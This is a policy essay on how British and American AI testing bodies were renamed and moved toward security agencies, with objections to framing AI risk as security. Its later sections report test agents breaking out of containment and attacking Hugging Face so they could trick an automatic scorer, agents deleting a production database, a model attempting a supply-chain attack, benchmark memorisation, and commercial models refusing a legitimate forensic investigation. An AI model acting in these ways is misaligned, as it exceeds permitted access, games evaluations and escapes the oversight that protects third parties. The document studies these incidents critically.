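Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. A few days earlier, Britain and the United States had declined to sign an international declaration at an AI summit in Paris. In the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, Kyle said that the institute's work "won't change". But under the same announcement, the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, and it would gain a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing. One of the team's first subjects would be the use of AI to make child sexual abuse images.

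Kyle (2025) gave more detail on 24 February in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the House of Commons science and technology committee. Other programmes in his department would deal with bias, he wrote, including one called the Fairness Innovation Challenge. He named three main security partners:

- The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, part of the Ministry of Defence, which was helping to assess the scientific abilities of AI models that could serve harmful ends.
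- The NCSC.
- The Laboratory for AI Security Research.

Kyle also kept accident risks within the institute's remit. Citing the International AI Safety Report, he warned that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them. He told Onwurah that the new name matched what the public expected of such a body, though he cited no survey.

In a written statement to Parliament the same day, Kyle (2025) went further, saying the name reflected priorities the team had "always focused on". The career experiment shows that this was an exaggeration.

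The new name also changed what the government meant by "AI security". In 2023 DSIT had defined "AI security" as protecting AI systems from attack, and "AI safety" as preventing deliberate or accidental harm from AI. Under those definitions, most of the work Kyle described, such as testing whether a model could help someone make a weapon or commit fraud, was safety work. He could therefore rename the institute without changing most of its projects.

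### Staff, money and jobs

The institute kept growing. *AI Safety Institute* (Hogarth, 2024) reported 23 technical researchers in February 2024, and by June 2026 AISI had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in funding. Much of this money would probably have come anyway, since DSIT had promised in 2023 to maintain the Taskforce's level of funding for the rest of the decade, provided the institute still needed it.

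In October 2026 the government announced another £120 million for the institute, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The Treasury listed it under "AI Security", beside money for cyber defence and protection against biological threats. It said the money would fund testing, research and technical standards, but did not break the sum down by subject.

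The clearest change in personnel was the director. Oliver Ilott, the first director, had come from the prime minister's office. Adam Beaumont, who became interim director in 2025, had been GCHQ's chief AI officer. His appointment brought the institute closer to the intelligence agencies, though GCHQ's director had been advising it since 2023. Geoffrey Irving, an alignment researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, remained chief scientist.

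Job advertisements give some evidence of the institute's priorities, but too few are known to show the overall balance. In February 2024 the institute was seeking team leaders for its cyber and safeguards work. In March 2025, a month after it was renamed the AI Security Institute, it was recruiting researchers to counter misuse and others to prevent loss of control. That July it advertised for someone to lead the criminal misuse work, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute targets cybercrime in hiring push* (2025). The new team thus added to the older research on misaligned AI without replacing it.

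### Research after the renaming

The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*, published in May 2025, listed six areas of risk: cyber misuse, dual-use science, criminal misuse, autonomous systems, societal resilience and human influence. Separate teams worked on solutions, including safeguards, alignment and control. (Control research tries to stop an AI system from doing serious damage even if its goals are wrong.)

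The criminal misuse team worked with other parts of government to write questions a criminal might ask, such as how to embezzle money without alerting the auditors. It put many rewordings of these questions to various models and used another model to judge whether each answer gave substantial help. These early tests covered only text and one question at a time, so they revealed little about what a fraudster might get from a longer conversation. They also measured whether a model would comply, not whether its advice would make a crime easier.

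Work on societal resilience was new in 2025. The institute planned to study dangers such as overreliance on AI, disruption to the labour market and failures in critical infrastructure. It also planned to study whether people benefit from asking AI for career advice or whether the advice harms their wellbeing. The similar earlier experiment had tested whether a model treated poorer teenagers differently.

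AISI's website lists 25 posts from the year before the renaming and 72 from then until 26 October 2026. The table gives a rough comparison of the two periods. It groups the posts by subject, based on their titles and summaries, and leaves out those mainly about partnerships, general testing methods or other subjects.

| Main subject | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI, control and oversight | 1 | 17 |
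| Cyberattacks and cyber defence | 1 | 9 |
| Effects on people and society | 2 | 8 |
| Crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse | 0 | 3 |

Many of the early posts were announcements from a young organisation, so the growth in each row matters less than the balance between topics in the last column. Posts about AI systems that might escape control outnumbered posts about hacking by almost two to one. No title in either period mentioned bias.

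The public list probably understates the institute's security work. AISI withholds sensitive results, and it left the details of its dual-use science research out of the 2025 agenda. Counting posts also gives a small experiment the same weight as a range that took months to build. The list is still good evidence that work on misaligned AI continued, because a government that wanted to end such research would be unlikely to keep publishing it.

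In 2026 the cyber tests, which were meant to measure what a model could do for an attacker, also raised questions about alignment. During a routine exercise, AI agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations outside the test. AISI disclosed the incident and later examined why one of the models, Mythos 5, had on its own attempted a supply-chain attack, an attack on software or services that other people rely on.

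### The alignment grants

AISI's grants fit less easily with a narrow idea of security. Before the renaming, its main grant programme was for "systemic safety", meaning the wider risks of using AI throughout society. The UK government's *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely* put the total at £8.5 million, with £4 million for a first round of about 20 projects. The institute announced the 20 winners in April 2025, so the renaming did not stop the programme.

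The institute then opened a larger fund for research on alignment. ResearchConnect's *AI Security Institute Opens £15 Million Funding Programme to Tackle Risks* (2025) reported that applicants anywhere in the world could apply for between £50,000 and £1 million. By February 2026 the fund had chosen 60 projects and grown to £27 million, more than three times the total for systemic safety. Some of that money came from outside partners rather than the government.

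The institute's alignment researchers work on problems far from ordinary police or intelligence work. One of their aims is to find mathematical arguments that an AI system will remain honest even if it becomes much more capable than people. They wrote in *UK AISI’s Alignment Team* that "No known technical mitigations are reliable past AGI." This is close to the concern in Yudkowsky's dialogues, but the institute's work is publicly funded and labelled as security.

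### The dispute over the new name

Hogarth defended the renaming by saying that the institute's focus "from the start has been on security". Say reports in *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* that Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how data and AI affect society, was deeply concerned that the government had explicitly removed bias from the AI Security Institute's scope. He feared that it might now focus only on a much narrower set of risks. Full Fact, a fact-checking charity, also objected to the change.

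Hogarth's claim is partly right, since security was a main focus from the start, though not the only one. Senior security officials advised the Taskforce from its first months, and its researchers studied cyberattacks and weapons before the institute opened. But DSIT also made societal impacts, explicitly including discrimination, one of the four original areas, and the institute ran its own experiments on the subject.

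The record therefore supports Birtwistle on bias, although the institute had largely stopped working on it before Kyle made the exclusion official. Kyle's answer that other programmes would cover bias was incomplete. He described the Fairness Innovation Challenge as support for developing solutions, whereas AISI can test leading models before their release. The government has lost a convenient way to check whether the next model will give poorer teenagers worse advice.

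There is less evidence for Birtwistle's broader fear. The institute has since studied political persuasion, what chatbots tell voters, and AI's effect on productivity at work. Of the wider issues he raised, the institute now covers jobs in its research on societal resilience, but its six areas of risk do not include inequality or the environment.

By 2025 Khlaaf was chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, another research group that studies AI's effects on society. Khlaaf (2025) welcomed the possibility that AISI would examine the dangers of using frontier models in defence, such as the theft of sensitive training data, but warned that superficial checks made in the name of security could give unsafe systems official approval. She wanted independent evaluation, protected from partnerships with industry. The government had announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services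 in the same press release as the institute's new name.

AISI does not formally approve models. Ilott and Leung wrote in 2024 that it would never endorse a model as safe, and it has since published results that developers might not welcome, including a way to defeat some of the strongest safeguards. But Khlaaf's point about independence still applies. In November 2024 the government planned to give the institute a basis in law, but in September 2025 AISI described its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary. A tester that relies on companies for early access has a reason to stay on good terms with them, and when it keeps many of its results secret, outsiders can't easily tell whether this affects its judgement.

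## The US institute, the NSA and the White House

Britain kept its AI institute in a civilian ministry after renaming it, although the interim director came from GCHQ. In the United States, authority over testing has moved. In early 2026, a small Commerce Department office was the main government body testing frontier models before release. By autumn, the director of the NSA could decide which models deserved special scrutiny, and the director of national intelligence led the White House's AI task force.

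### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

The Biden administration created the US AI Safety Institute within NIST, the Commerce Department agency that develops measurements and standards. NIST could not stop a company from releasing a model. The institute relied on voluntary agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, which let it test their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for Congress, notes that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and did not cover every frontier developer.

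Security agencies also took part in this work. The institute, part of the Commerce Department, tests models and convenes the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from across government who focus on AI and national security. Some of them join its evaluations and give feedback on the results. The NSA has mainly helped to protect models. In a memorandum of June 2026, the president told the NSA's AI Security Center to help companies secure their data centres and advanced AI.

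In 2025 Howard Lutnick, President Trump's commerce secretary, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and made it the industry's main government contact for testing. The word "safety" disappeared from the name, as it did in Britain, but the office kept testing for dangerous abilities.

Part of CAISI's job was to tell the government how American AI compared with foreign AI, as it did when it evaluated models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. DeepSeek publishes its weights, so a foreign government can test its models without asking. Officials test these models for a different purpose than new American ones. They want to know how far behind the rival is and what risks its models pose to users, but they have little hope of persuading the developer to fix what they find. Because a government competing with China may welcome bad results for a Chinese model, other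 researchers need to see how the testers reached those results.

### Two directors and three agreements

In April 2026 the White House asked CAISI's director, a former Anthropic researcher, to resign after only a few days in the job. Some officials blamed his removal on the administration's feud with Anthropic, according to a Wall Street Journal article that the Hindustan Times carried as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The next director, Chris Fall, stayed for three months. Bennet (2026) reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* that the head of NIST, Arvind Raman, would run the centre in the interim. He was still running it in November.

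Between these departures, in May, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with weakened or missing safeguards. The agreements also allowed testing in classified environments, so a civilian office could already draw on secret information and on colleagues with security clearances.

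White House officials told CAISI to take the announcement down while they finished an executive order on the same subject. According to the Journal, models such as Anthropic's Mythos had disrupted the administration's hands-off approach to AI. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, and Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, wanted the testing to give more weight to security. This sequence is some evidence that a jump in models' hacking ability did more to involve the security agencies than years of talk about adversaries, though the 2025 renaming came before Mythos.

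### How Executive Order 14409 works

Trump signed the order on 2 June. The Federal Register printed it as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Suppose a company has trained a model that can write exploits for unknown flaws. Under the order, it could do the following:

1. The company asks the government whether the model is a "covered frontier model", meaning one whose cyber abilities pass a certain threshold.
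2. Officials assess the model using a classified benchmark. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others at the Pentagon.
3. If the model qualifies, the company gives the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The company and the government choose these partners together. They receive the model early so that they can improve the security of critical infrastructure.
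5. The company releases the model more widely when it likes. The order does not authorise any compulsory licence or permit.

The 30 days come before the partners get access, so they don't necessarily end with a public launch. The arrangement resembles Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave defenders a head start, except that the government now helps choose the defenders. Thirty days is probably enough to run existing tests, but it would be too short to build a new one for an unfamiliar danger, since AISI needed five months to build Zero Energy.

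The order directs the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to design the benchmark and the framework. They must consult NIST's director, but the order does not require the NSA's director to consult him about designating models. The order never mentions CAISI. Some officials told the Journal that the order gave a new group the work that CAISI was already doing.

| | CAISI's agreements | Executive Order 14409 |
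|---|---|---|
| Who runs the process | A civilian office in the Commerce Department | The Treasury, the NSA and CISA, with the NSA's director deciding on designation |
| What it covers | Risks to national security, including cyberattacks and biological weapons | Cyber abilities |
| Access to models | Before and after release | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners |
| Published results | Some, until June 2026 | None required |
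| Companies' participation | Voluntary | Voluntary |

The narrow scope matters because a model could be very helpful to someone making a biological weapon, or very good at evading its developer's control, without passing a hacking test. The Congressional Research Service sees the order as part of a shift in federal policy from AI safety to AI security. It also notes that the order leaves "covered frontier model" undefined and provides no new money, that major developers could decline to take part, and that a government store of secrets about models would attract spies.

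A separate part of the order sets up a voluntary AI cybersecurity clearinghouse for companies, led by the Treasury with the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director. It is supposed to coordinate searches for software flaws, check which flaws are real, and decide which need patches first. This addresses a real problem, because maintainers of projects such as curl have been receiving more flaw reports than they can handle. But the Treasury had not specifically requested money for it in the 2027 budget.

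The NSA's place in the clearinghouse is awkward because the agency may want to exploit some of the reported flaws before anyone fixes them. The order does not bar the NSA from using what it learns this way. Such a ban would give software companies more reason to join.

### The halt to public reports

About a week after Trump signed the order, the Journal reported that Cairncross and other officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while agencies carried out the order. CAISI continued testing for the government. OpenAI argued for giving CAISI more money and responsibility, perhaps partly because the company already knew the testers and could predict how they worked.

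The halt continued past the order's deadlines. Members of Congress began asking about it in August. In November, AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* found that the centre had still not resumed publishing its research. The centre's budget was $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. The centre did produce the October guidance on AI incidents with the NSA's centre and CISA, according to Executive Gov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, but that document doesn't describe how any particular model performed.

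### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

In June the administration also went beyond asking for cooperation and used export-control powers against Anthropic's Mythos 5. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had released alongside it, was temporarily unavailable after the government intervened. The Congressional Research Service describes the administration as "requiring Anthropic to suspend access" to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities, and suggests that Congress consider how such action affects companies' willingness to comply with the order.

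A company might submit its next model early, hoping to avoid a sudden ban after launch, or it might hesitate to show its most capable model to officials who have other legal means of blocking it. Either way, the review is less voluntary in practice than the text of the order suggests, at least for a company on bad terms with the White House.

Some of the harm falls on customers. In June, Hickok (2026), president of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, predicted in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* that few foreign businesses would want to depend on American models that could be "unplugged overnight". Hickok expected customers abroad to look for other suppliers. A hospital or bank that had built a service on Fable 5 would have had good reason to want a backup.

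### An unpublished framework

The order gave agencies until 1 August to design the voluntary framework, and the White House said on 3 August that it was finished. But *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported that officials had not released the framework, the measures used in the tests or the date when companies would start using it. CBS News found on 10 September that the framework was still unpublished.

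Keeping the test questions secret is reasonable. The framework should also contain less sensitive information, such as how a company applies, who may see its model and what happens if it disagrees with a decision. A smaller developer needs this information to decide whether to take part, and publishing it would not help an attacker.

### Whether the NSA should decide

The NSA's staff know a great deal about which attacks work against well-protected targets, and some of what they know about rival states' methods is classified. A civilian tester without that knowledge might fail a model for an ability that attackers already have, or miss one that would be new to them. The NSA also has cleared staff and facilities for classified work, both of which a small office would have to acquire.

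There is also a good case for keeping the benchmark secret. Hickok, who criticizes the order, accepts that classification stops adversaries from working out which exploits the government can detect. Classification also keeps the questions out of training data, so a model can't score well by remembering the answers, as GPT-6 Astra may have done on ExploitBench.

These are strong reasons for the NSA to help with testing, but weaker reasons to give its director the final decision, because CAISI could already test in classified environments and bring in experts through TRAINS. The White House's other reason is administrative. One of its officials complained of poor coordination with the Commerce Department, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). That may well have been true, but the White House had probably made coordination harder by removing one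 of CAISI's directors and taking down its announcement.

Hickok objects mainly to the order's secrecy. The order does not require an unclassified summary for Congress or give any role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies. Even some of a model's own developers might not learn how it scored, because they lack clearances. She contrasts this with drug approval and vehicle safety, where the government publishes its criteria and keeps records that courts and outside experts can eventually examine. The comparison is imperfect, since publishing a model's test results might help people cause harm in a way that publishing crash-test results doesn't, but it shows that a government can protect some details and still explain its decisions.

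The NSA may also have mixed motives, because a model that could help criminals break into computers could also help a signals agency do so. Three days after the order, Trump signed the memorandum directing national security agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff. The NSA is therefore a likely customer for the models that its director judges, and it may see them before almost anyone else outside the company. Nothing suggests that this has affected a decision, but few outsiders would know because the decisions are classified.

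In October, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objected that the NSA's director both sets the standard and judges which models meet it, so nobody independent can catch a mistake. The order's wording is less clear. It directs agencies to "determine the threshold" for designating a model, then gives "such a determination" to the NSA's director, which could mean choosing the threshold, applying it to each model, or both. The Federation reads it as both. The framework may settle the question, but it is unpublished, so a company deciding whether to submit a model can't check.

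The Federation proposes two changes:

- **Outside assessors.** The Pentagon would appoint federally funded research centres to check the evaluations. Candidates include a MITRE centre and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure buildings and technical staff. Officials would still make the final decision.
- **Published criteria for trusted partners.** NIST would consult the NSA and CISA and then publish the qualifications that an organisation needs for early access.

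The second change would be simple to make and hard to object to. Early access to a model that finds flaws is valuable, and without published criteria a water company can't tell whether officials turned it down because its security was weak or because it lacked political connections in Washington.

Outside assessors would help catch technical errors. The research centres' contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI developers. They do depend on the government, though, and several work closely with the agencies whose judgement they would be checking. They would be better placed to notice a badly designed test than to resist a department that wanted a particular result. A regular unclassified report to Congress, giving the number of models tested, the number designated and the reasons in general terms, would be a useful addition in light of Hickok's complaints. Neither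 proposal would extend the order beyond hacking.

### CAISI moves closer to the White House

On 29 September Trump ordered the executive branch to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). CAISI became CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and the NSA's centre became the Super Intelligence Security Center.

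On 12 October, Reuters relayed a report that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and answer to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy. In November, two former officials told AP that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that officials might tone down the centre's findings to please the industry, while others thought that being closer to the president could bring it more influence and money. Both could happen, and regular publication would let outsiders see whether the findings had changed.

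### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal AI policy. Clayton's Senate confirmation hearing for the intelligence post was in July 2026, and his earlier career was outside intelligence. He is a former US attorney, according to Mint's *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn’t leave workers behind*, and he chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial markets regulator, in Trump's first term. He has pointed to the Commission and the Federal Reserve as models for managing risk.

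The vice-chairs are Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission; and Scott Kupor, head of the government's personnel office. None of the three comes from an intelligence agency. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to AP's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). An intelligence office has gained authority over AI, but few intelligence professionals have visibly taken charge, so the change is weak evidence that people from that profession have moved into AI risk work.

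Clayton and Cairncross lead the work on the accord that six AI companies signed in September, and Michael is building the system developers will use to report incidents, as Stan describes. The task force has also asked the president's science advisers for a report on cybersecurity, biological and other dual-use risks, and on "model control and accountability". The last topic adds the accident framing, which the June order left out.

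Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research group, told AP that the choice of leaders presents model safety as a matter for secrecy and executive discretion, and pushes aside privacy, consumer protection and civil rights. His worry about secrecy fits the events of the summer, but the reported charter is broader than he suggests. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the group must also cover civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible downsides of too much regulation. Some Democrats in Congress had a different criticism, that a task force can't take the place of legally binding safeguards.

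The Justice Department announced its own task force on 5 November to coordinate investigations and advise on prosecutions. It includes the FBI and the department's National Security Division. The founding memorandum focuses on misuse by foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudulent companies, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*.

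In early December Clayton's group met the companies that had signed the accord. The companies agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 and to aim to have a board committee review their compliance by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They also promised controls to stop their models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways. These commitments are voluntary, and each company will choose and pay its own auditor unless the government sets other terms. In AP's November report, Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights group, had asked what government testers were for if companies also arranged their own evaluations.

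One answer is that government testers can use classified information and don't need the company to pay them. Clayton's group could recommend giving CAISSI a legal basis, a larger budget or permission to publish again. The group's report is due on 1 February 2027 if the 120 days began with Trump's announcement, or on 12 February if they began with the first formal meeting.

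## Objections to treating AI risk as a security problem

President Trump moved a question about commercial products into a classified process when he let the NSA's director decide which AI models need special scrutiny. Political scientists call this kind of change securitisation. In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde argued that an issue becomes a security issue only when someone with authority persuades an audience that a threat endangers the survival of something it values, and the audience accepts measures it would normally reject. This can happen whether or not the threat is real.

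Issues treated as security problems tend to attract more attention than more damaging issues that aren't. De Wilde and a co-author later gave the example of road accidents, which killed about 150,000 people a year in 56 countries. Terrorism killed about 5,300 a year worldwide between 1994 and 2004, yet it ranked far higher among security concerns.

People other than security officials also securitise AI. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026), a comparison of the United States, the EU and China, treats warnings about existential risk as securitising moves because they mobilise political attention, authority and resources. On this view, people worried about runaway AI used the language of emergency before the intelligence agencies became involved.

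### AI agents that attack without instructions

The first objection is that focusing on spies and criminals will leave too little attention for finding out why a model might do harm while trying to complete a task its own developer set. Security teams usually begin by asking who might attack and how to keep them out, but in this case there is no outsider to exclude.

Tribune Online's *What Happens When Autonomous AI Agents Go Rogue?* lists several cases from 2026: Claude models entered the systems of three organisations between April and July, a Gemini model entered the systems of three companies in May, and an OpenAI agent accessed an Australian government Medicare statistics portal in June.

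The best-documented case is the July attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. The models had fewer safeguards than the public versions, and controls were meant to keep them off the internet. Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents communicated on an unauthorised message board and 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data. Hugging Face said the only customer content they accessed was five datasets that seemed to be related to hacking tests, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

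The timeline combines these accounts with Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) and CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices agents using the message board and reaching the internet |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, but on-call staff let the test continue |
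| 4–7 July | An internal service fails; the security team repairs it and testing resumes |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was responsible |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the attack affected its data |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to its own agents |
| 21 July | OpenAI says publicly that its models were responsible |

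### Who investigated, and whether security methods helped

Hugging Face worked with outside forensic specialists and reported the attack to law enforcement. OpenAI consulted the security company CrowdStrike. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked on site at OpenAI over a total of six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined why the agents had acted as they did.

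They found that the agents had already worked out how to produce the test's answers by cheating. In the agents' recorded reasoning, the most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it into accepting those answers. Others joined to find solutions to particular tasks, or to obtain credentials and infrastructure that the agents could share. OpenAI says its scorer did not make the check the agents were trying to get round, so the attack did not raise their scores.

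According to Greenblatt's summary, the investigation covered only 7 to 13 July, the period OpenAI had defined as in scope, and did not examine how effective OpenAI's safeguards were or how much damage was done. The investigators took no payment from OpenAI.

The events of early July support the objection. OpenAI's security team treated the failure of the internal service as a security incident. It removed exposed credentials, blocked a known route to greater access and rebuilt the service. Testing then restarted, and within a week the agents had broken into Hugging Face. The repair addressed the weakness the agents had used but not their tendency to look for another. OpenAI writes in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first understood the Hugging Face attack "primarily as a security issue" and only later as the result of misaligned behaviour.

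Security methods worked better at Hugging Face. The company's monitoring detected the intrusion, and its staff closed the entry point, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced stolen credentials. They wrongly assumed that an attacker was using an unidentified model, but this did little harm because containing an intrusion doesn't require knowing the motive behind it.

The same assumption caused trouble during the investigation. Hugging Face tried to use leading commercial models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. The models' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company switched to an openly available model and finished in hours work that would usually take days.

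Better security practice at OpenAI might have prevented the attack, since staff had seen warnings in May and June. OpenAI says its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That claim is a little generous, because OpenAI had improved the system using what it learned from the incident. Detection seems to have become faster. California alleges in its lawsuit against the company that OpenAI noticed within minutes when another agent escaped its test environment on 20 September, but that the run continued for two more hours before people stopped it.

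The usual reply to the objection is that security teams already know how to deal with insiders. *AI Agents Have Become an Insider-Risk Problem* (Schuett, 2026), a trade article, cites the Hugging Face attack as evidence that traditional controls are not enough for software that can have legitimate credentials. IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?* describes a simpler failure at PocketOS, which makes software for car businesses. An agent encountered mismatched credentials during a routine task and deleted a production database and its backups. Limits on what the agent could delete would have prevented this, whatever caused the behaviour. David Soto, a security chief quoted in the article, thought existing government rules should cover agents too, but called official efforts so far "barely starting".

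But limiting an agent's access won't explain its behaviour. OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded models for getting round technical limits, which may have made the attack more likely. It is now training models to stop when a task is impossible and to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents. METR wants independent researchers to trace such behaviour back to training, according to The Decoder. The objection is therefore largely right when the aim is to prevent a recurrence, but much weaker when the aim is to detect and contain an attack.

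Treating the model as the intruder can also make its developer look like another victim. In *There are no “rogue” AI agents*, Higgins (2026) argues that the word "rogue" lets companies avoid blame, and that nothing appears to have forbidden OpenAI's agents from entering outside databases. The second claim doesn't fit the July case, where OpenAI had tried to isolate its agents, but he is right that people chose how to train and test these models. California is suing OpenAI under public nuisance and unfair competition law, alleging that the company lost control of its agents more than 80 times and had made 27 of the incidents public. No court has yet tested these claims.

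### Lower safety standards

Heidy Khlaaf, who worked with Britain's AI taskforce, objects that claims about national security make AI less safe. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) starts with how older industries decide whether a machine is safe enough. Elected representatives, regulators and experts first settle how much risk the public will accept. Engineers must then show that a particular system, used for a particular purpose, stays below that limit.

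The nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr, who had worked on the Manhattan Project, proposed that nuclear power should cause no more than about 100 deaths a year per million people, similar to the risks of everyday life. He developed his methods during the nuclear arms race, so Khlaaf and Myers West reject the idea that competition with China leaves no time to set such a limit for AI.

Critics argue that AI companies and AI safety groups have taken over the decision about how much risk is acceptable. The companies' policies refer to dangers such as "large-scale catastrophe" without giving an acceptable probability or number of deaths. The companies also use familiar terms in new ways. A safety case traditionally shows that a system meets a limit set beforehand, whereas Google DeepMind's framework used one to help set the target. Officials who know the older meaning may think a model has passed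 a stricter test than it has.

Their main concern is military use. A US Defense Department task force on generative AI tested models for general capabilities instead of starting from established defence standards. A unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation" then replaced the task force. The Navy's chief information officer had said that commercial models were not recommended for operational use. This is good evidence of haste, but it doesn't show that anybody relaxed a written safety standard.

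Defenders of the companies' approach can answer that numerical limits work best when engineers have failure data and know how people will use the system, which is rarely true of a general-purpose model. Khlaaf and Myers West also described claims about what models might do autonomously as speculative, but since July 2026 that has been hard to maintain about claims of autonomous hacking.

Their question about who decides how much risk is acceptable is harder to answer. OpenAI chose the safeguards for its hacking tests, and Hugging Face had no say in how much risk those tests posed to it. A regulator could have limited the risk to outsiders without a precise failure rate, for example by requiring full monitoring to be in place before any test of a model that might break out.

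### Arms races and secrecy

The third objection, nearly as old as the security framing, is that talk of an AI race, like a real race, could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and make conflict more likely. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) raised it in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*. They thought the rhetoric partly reflected national ambitions such as China's and real competition for researchers, but they wanted to find ways of describing AI that would encourage cooperation.

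Ó hÉigeartaigh also co-wrote the 2018 Malicious Use report. He evidently thought one could warn about criminal and hostile uses of AI without telling governments to race each other.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes his later, sharper criticism that the story of a US–China race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a passage adding that many prominent promoters stand to benefit through investments and looser rules, and that the real race is mostly between American companies.

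There is evidence that people use the story of an AI race with China to oppose safety rules. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, based on research that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, describes technology companies promoting the story in newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings. In an essay opposing safety regulation, the investor Marc Andreessen called Chinese dominance the greatest risk from AI. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) gives the example of Senator Ted Cruz, who said that America would beat China by innovating faster, not by adopting European-style rules. OpenAI has also used the race to argue against copyright rules, according to *Against racing to AGI* (2025).

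In his RUSI commentary, Johansmeyer warned that prematurely treating AI as a security threat could cause unnecessary escalation, especially if governments chose deterrence, as he thinks they mistakenly did with cyber. The proposal in *Superintelligence Strategy* for states to sabotage one another's AI projects is a good example of what worried him. He also thought an exaggerated AI threat would compete for attention with more immediate problems, including Russian aggression, food security and climate change.

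The best reply is that a threat can be real even when companies profit from talking about it. Anthropic reports that Chinese state-sponsored hackers used Claude to spy on other organisations, and a developer would not make the world more peaceful by ignoring thieves. Governments have also kept much less secret about AI than they did about nuclear weapons. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* says that secrecy and technology controls had not reached nuclear levels by October 2026, though the American testing framework and its benchmark are secret.

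Whether a security measure intensifies an AI race depends partly on its purpose. Rivals have little reason to object when a company protects its model weights from criminals, but when the purpose is to preserve a national lead, every improvement gives rival countries a reason to speed up or spy harder. The national-lead argument has been prominent in appeals to Washington, so the objection has some force even against sensible protections.

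### Discrimination and unequal performance

The fourth objection is that institutions built around security will overlook harms that involve no attacker, stolen asset or threat to the state, because their staff, partners and tests are all meant for security threats. One such harm is a model giving worse career advice to poorer teenagers. The clearest evidence for this objection is Britain's decision to exclude bias from the AI Security Institute's remit.

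Defenders of the security approach usually argue for a division of labour. Hacking specialists may be poor judges of discrimination, and other officials already enforce equality and consumer law. California's case against OpenAI shows that ordinary law can deal with some AI harms. But this division works only if another body has the staff to test models and can see them before release.

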